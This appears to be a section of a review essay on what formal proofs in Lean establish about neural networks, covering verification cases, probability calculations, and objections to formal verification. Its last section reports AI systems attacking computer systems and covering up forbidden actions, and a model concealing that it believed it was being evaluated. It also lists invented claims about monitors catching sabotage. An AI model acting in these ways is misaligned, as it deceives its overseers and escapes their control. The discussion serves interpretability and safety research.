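The cases so far range from a compiler used in nuclear plants to a definition so loose that almost any explanation satisfies it. In the table, "measured" means the fact came from running a model, and "assumed" means it is taken for granted in the argument.

| Case | Proved | Tool | Measured | Assumed | Inputs covered | What formalising changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
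| CompCert | Compiled code does only what the C program allows | Rocq | Nothing | Formal models of C and the processor | Every program the compiler accepts | Testers found almost no bugs in the proved part |
| Robustness certificates | No input in a set gives a forbidden output | Neural network verifiers | Nothing | Usually exact real arithmetic | Every input in the set | A guarantee replaced a search for failures |
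| Max-of-K | Accuracy is at least *b* | Pen and paper, PyTorch | Nothing | Rounding does no harm | All sequences, equally likely | An explanation received a score |
| Circuits in image networks | Circuit and network differ by at most *δ* | α,β-CROWN | Nothing | The verifier is sound | Images very close to a few chosen ones | Most circuits found by sampling turned out to be fragile |
| SAEs and transcoders | Error is at most *δ* in a box | CORA, with Lean for added steps | The box, from sampled paraphrases | CORA is sound | Every activation in the box | The algebra became more reliable |
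| BlockCert | Block errors add up to a bounded total | Lean | Block errors on a few short prompts | Lipschitz constants | All inputs in the theorem, a few prompts in the evidence | The premises of a global bound became explicit |
| SAE identifiability | Two accurate SAEs nearly agree | Lean, with one step on paper | Reconstruction error | Geometry, richness and diversity | Almost all inputs from one distribution | One condition changed and two others disappeared |
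| Head complexity | Parity of *n* bits needs *n* heads | Lean | Nothing | One layer, no MLP | Every bit string, for all weights | AI-written proofs received a check |
| Causal abstraction | With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for the task fits | Pen and paper | Nothing | Layers keep inputs distinct | All inputs | The definition turned out to be too permissive |

Whether a proof assistant checked an argument is a poor guide to how much the result establishes about a trained network. The Max-of-K bounds are among the firmest results in the table, although no proof assistant has checked them. Lean's kernel accepted BlockCert's theorem, but its conclusion about TinyLlama depends on constants whose values nobody can prove.

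The "measured" column has more entries for theorems that come closer to describing a language model reading ordinary text. CompCert and the head-complexity theorems need no measurements because they describe objects that people defined. Researchers have to sample the activations that paraphrases of a sentence can produce, because no definition specifies them.

The last column includes both clearer claims and better evidence. BlockCert's theorem mainly made a claim clearer. Years of testing suggest that CompCert's proof prevented errors. In the causal abstraction case, writing an exact definition exposed a serious problem without a proof assistant.

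### An argument as a product of probabilities

A rough calculation shows when a machine-checked proof makes a large difference. Suppose a researcher argues that an SAE's features are stable across training runs. There is a 0.7 probability that all the premises hold and a 0.95 probability that the informal proof is valid. The argument then supports its conclusion with probability 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

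If the researcher formalises the proof in Lean, the deduction becomes nearly certain, say 0.999. But the formal statement may not match the claim, which adds another possible source of error. If it matches with probability 0.98, the product is 0.7 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 0.685.

| Argument | Premises | Proof | Statement matches | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good informal proof | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | 0.665 |
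| Lean proof | 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.685 |
| Good informal proof, better premises | 0.9 | 0.95 | – | 0.855 |
| Doubtful informal proof | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.42 |

Formalising a good proof adds 2 percentage points, while better evidence for the premises adds 19. Formalising a doubtful proof raises the product from 0.42 to 0.685, a gain of about 27 points. No proof can raise the product above 0.7 while confidence in the premises stays at 0.7.

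These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation treats the factors as independent. Each product is a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails. The SAE might be stable for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. If there is an even chance of that whenever the argument fails, the first two rows become 0.83 and 0.84, and formalising adds only one percentage point.

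When the informal proof is good, it matters little whether the two factors are independent. The probability that the premises and the proof both hold is between 0.65 and 0.7 however the factors are related. For the doubtful proof, the range is much wider, from 0.3 to 0.6.

The 0.98 for the statement is too high if only software checks it. In Mei and Douglas's test, 4.8% of the statements their method accepted were wrong. Using 0.952 instead gives a product of 0.666, which is no real improvement on the informal proof. The 0.95 for a good informal proof may also be too high, since a conference accepted the paper by Nelson and colleagues with a broken step in its main proof.

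A researcher who formalises a proof can also keep the informal one. The deduction then fails only if both proofs are faulty, and if their faults are independent, the product rises to 0.699. In practice, a single misunderstanding can affect both proofs, so their faults may not be independent.

The first factor often covers a long list of premises. The theorem that Andric applied to TinyLlama needs an error limit for each of 22 blocks. If each limit had an independent 0.98 chance of holding, all of them would hold with probability 0.64, even before accounting for the Lipschitz constants. Formalising can help by shortening the list, as it did for Nelson and colleagues. But for their SAEs on Pythia-160M, the first factor is zero because the measured errors are larger than the theorem allows, and a Lean proof cannot compensate for that.

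### The case for Lean certificates in machine learning theory

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, propose that papers in machine learning theory should increasingly include Lean proofs, particularly when the results are about self-contained toy models. Their own paper includes such proofs. It studies tree tensor networks, simplified networks that combine their inputs in a branching structure. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the error worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. One main theorem is that a tree tensor network has no such points if it can represent the target exactly and its weights meet a minimum-size condition.

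AI models wrote the Lean proofs of the two main theorems, and the tool comparator checked them. The researchers reviewed the formal statements and the definitions behind them but did not audit the proofs line by line. Miranda recommends this division of labour.

Formalising the proofs exposed one small gap. A step in the argument shrinks each connection in the tree to the smallest size that can still carry the target. If the target is zero everywhere, that size is zero, but the network's definition requires every size to be positive. The paper now handles this case separately. Furman and colleagues report no major flaws, so their project resembles the row of the table where the informal proof was already good.

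They also argue that formal proofs are easier to reuse. Theorems about what a network can represent and how it learns can share one definition of the network, so readers can compare assumptions directly and later proofs can build on earlier ones. An earlier formalisation by Bentkamp and colleagues, about a type of convolutional network, produced a reusable tensor library and led to a simpler, more general proof. Viswanathan and colleagues released their Lean definitions of attention partly so that AI agents could use them in further interpretability research.

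Formalising adds more confidence when an argument builds on many earlier theorems. Suppose an argument relies on ten published theorems, each with an informal proof that is valid with probability 0.95. If errors are independent, the probability that all ten proofs are valid is about 0.60. If the theorems are in one Lean library, the kernel also checks that each one is applied exactly as stated, so only the final statement and its definitions have to match the intended claim. The probability that the whole deduction is correct then stays at about 0.98. Interpretability has few chains of theorems that long so far, but they would become more common if researchers built on each other's definitions.

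A weakness of the proposal is that it favours results that are easy to formalise. Furman and colleagues chose theorems that mostly need linear algebra and some graph theory, which Lean's mathematical library covers. They left out a corollary whose proof uses real algebraic geometry and geometric invariant theory. Few machine learning reviewers know those fields, so that proof may most need machine checking.

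Even a small gain in confidence can be worth having now that proofs take so little work. GPT-5.6 Sol put the head-complexity theorems into Lean in 22 minutes, and a gain of two percentage points may well justify that time, though someone still has to read the definitions.

### Theorems with imperfect assumptions

Almost every theorem about a toy model assumes something that is false of real networks. Defenders of such theorems argue that a proof is still useful if its assumptions are easier to believe than its conclusion was before the proof. If someone is 50% sure that a system is safe and 90% sure that a set of assumptions all hold, a valid proof that the assumptions imply safety should make them at least 90% sure of safety. Defenders also expect researchers to improve theorems in rounds, by proving a modest result, testing it in experiments, and relaxing whichever assumption turns out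 to be wrong. If the proof is valid and its prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions must be false, which narrows the search for the mistake.

This defence works best when a slightly false assumption makes the conclusion only slightly wrong, and the theorem often shows whether it does. In BlockCert's theorem, if all the true errors are 10% larger than the assumed ones, the bound should be 10% larger too. The bound is more sensitive to the Lipschitz constants. With 22 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, raising every constant from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the bound from 0.71 to 2.71. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues guarantees nothing once the reconstruction error passes a cut-off.

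Some idealisations can change which solution training reaches. A proof may treat training as a smooth path downhill, while real training moves in separate steps. Near a saddle point, where the error falls in some directions and rises in others, one step of ordinary size could carry the network past it and towards a different solution.

Furman and colleagues discuss a similar gap in their own work. Their theorems are about the average error over all inputs, whereas real training estimates that error from small random batches. To connect the two, they assume that the resulting noise is equally strong in every direction. They call this assumption unrealistic but expect the qualitative conclusions to hold without it. They may well be right, but the two theorems that Lean checked don't cover that claim. They also accept that only experiments can show whether a toy model's assumptions capture anything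 important about real networks.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, criticises several proposals to make AI safe through formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds likes verification and wants it to be one method among many, but thinks a lot of papers substantially over-claim.

Part of the criticism is about scale. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. This is still true of whole language models, but researchers have made progress on parts of them. Ladner and Althoff report verifying the replacement networks for both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time. The head-complexity theorems avoid the difficulty altogether because they cover all possible weights, so proving them doesn't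 require examining any particular model's weights.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that treating floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". Murray's experiments suggest that this is too strong, since rounding mattered little for networks that nobody had altered to exploit it. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close the gap between the proof and the running program by defining networks in Lean, so that both share one definition. Besides rounding, they list mismatches in how data is preprocessed or laid out in memory, and in the fast routines that a graphics processor substitutes for the plain ones.

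A harder objection to answer is that somebody must still show that a formal model of the world is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds raises it against proposals to prove that an AI system is safe according to such a model. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and would prefer that people think directly about what could go wrong. Fetzer made a similar argument about physical machines.

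In terms of the calculation, Hatfield-Dodds warns that the first factor may be low and that a proof cannot raise it. The warning is less serious for many interpretability theorems than for a theorem about DNA, because their premises are about activations, which researchers with access to a model can record as often as they like. It applies in full to claims about what a feature means or about text that people have not written yet.

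Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports a more modest plan, in which AI models write ordinary software along with proofs that it works. But Hatfield-Dodds doesn't see this plan as a substitute for AI safety research, because explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

### How people read "formally verified"

In the first example, the Lean proof raised the product from 0.665 to 0.685. A reader who thinks "formally verified" covers the whole claim might put it at 0.98 or higher, which is about 0.3 too high. That error would be far larger than the 0.02 the proof added. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof.

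One could test whether readers make this mistake by showing people the same result with and without the label and asking how likely they think it is to be true. The evidence from the cases here is weaker because it is mostly about what writers claim. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about over-claiming is one expert's impression. Miranda describes a colleague who noticed students feeling sure of findings they could not explain, but that was about AI assistants in general, not proofs.

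The wording of some abstracts does give reason to worry, because many people read only the abstract. BlockCert advertises "machine-checkable certificates that bound approximation error" in its abstract, along with a theorem that extends these local guarantees to the whole model. Andric explains the limits of both later in the paper. In their abstract, Ladner and Althoff present what they believe are the first "formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models", but they mention only in the main text that the sets of activations come from sampled paraphrases.

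Writers can also overstate their own results by accident, as Artificial Wasteland seems to have done in the 13 statements that went beyond its Lean files.

A more precise label takes little effort. Furman and colleagues print a small Lean logo in the margin beside the theorems that Lean has checked, so readers can see that the check does not cover the whole paper. For BlockCert, an accurate label might be "composition theorem proved in Lean, block errors measured on a few prompts, Lipschitz constants not proved to hold for all inputs". This is less impressive than "certified", but it lets readers judge each part separately.

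### Claims that have no theorem to state

Formal proofs can help only with claims that can be stated exactly, and some of the largest interpretability teams are moving towards claims that are harder to state exactly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic. The team's main aim used to be a full account of how neural networks work, in terms of their components and how these interact. Theorems about circuits and SAEs could contribute to such an account. The team now prioritises research it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

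Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. AI systems have already behaved badly, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. The team therefore wants to detect bad behaviour from a model's activations, trace its causes, and predict how training will affect later behaviour.

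The table gives invented examples of claims that this work might produce, each with a related statement that is exact enough to check.

| Claim | A related exact statement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model suspected a test but did not say so | A detector's score exceeds 0.9 on this transcript | Whether a high score means suspicion |
| The monitor catches sabotage | It flagged 97 of 100 labelled cases | Whether the labels are right, and whether future sabotage will look similar |
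| The model attacked because it took the target for a simulation | Deleting one direction stops the attack in a replay | Whether that direction represents the belief |
| New training data will make the model more honest | Its score on a fixed test rose from 80% to 90% | Whether the test measures honesty elsewhere |

Lean could check the arithmetic behind the middle column and, for the monitor, a confidence interval. But a safety team would act on the claims in the first column, and getting from the middle column to those claims takes experiments and judgement. A formal definition of "suspected" would not remove that step, because people would still have to argue that the definition captures what they mean.

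One of Anthropic's tools shows how large the difference can be. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models that are trained together. One turns an activation *h* into an English description, *V*(*h*), and the other turns the description back into an activation, *R*(*V*(*h*)). Training rewards the pair for making *R*(*V*(*h*)) close to *h*. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

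Here the obvious candidate for a theorem is a bound on the reconstruction error:

‖*R*(*V*(*h*)) − *h*‖ ≤ *ε* for every *h* in some set.

Even a proof with *ε* = 0 would not show that the descriptions are true. Suppose the first model writes "a recipe for soup" whenever the activation represents being evaluated, and the second model has learned to turn that phrase back into the same activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description is false. Such a private code seems unlikely, because both models begin as copies of the model under study, in which words already have their usual meanings. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. They also tested their audit findings in other ways, including using other interpretability techniques and changing the prompts.
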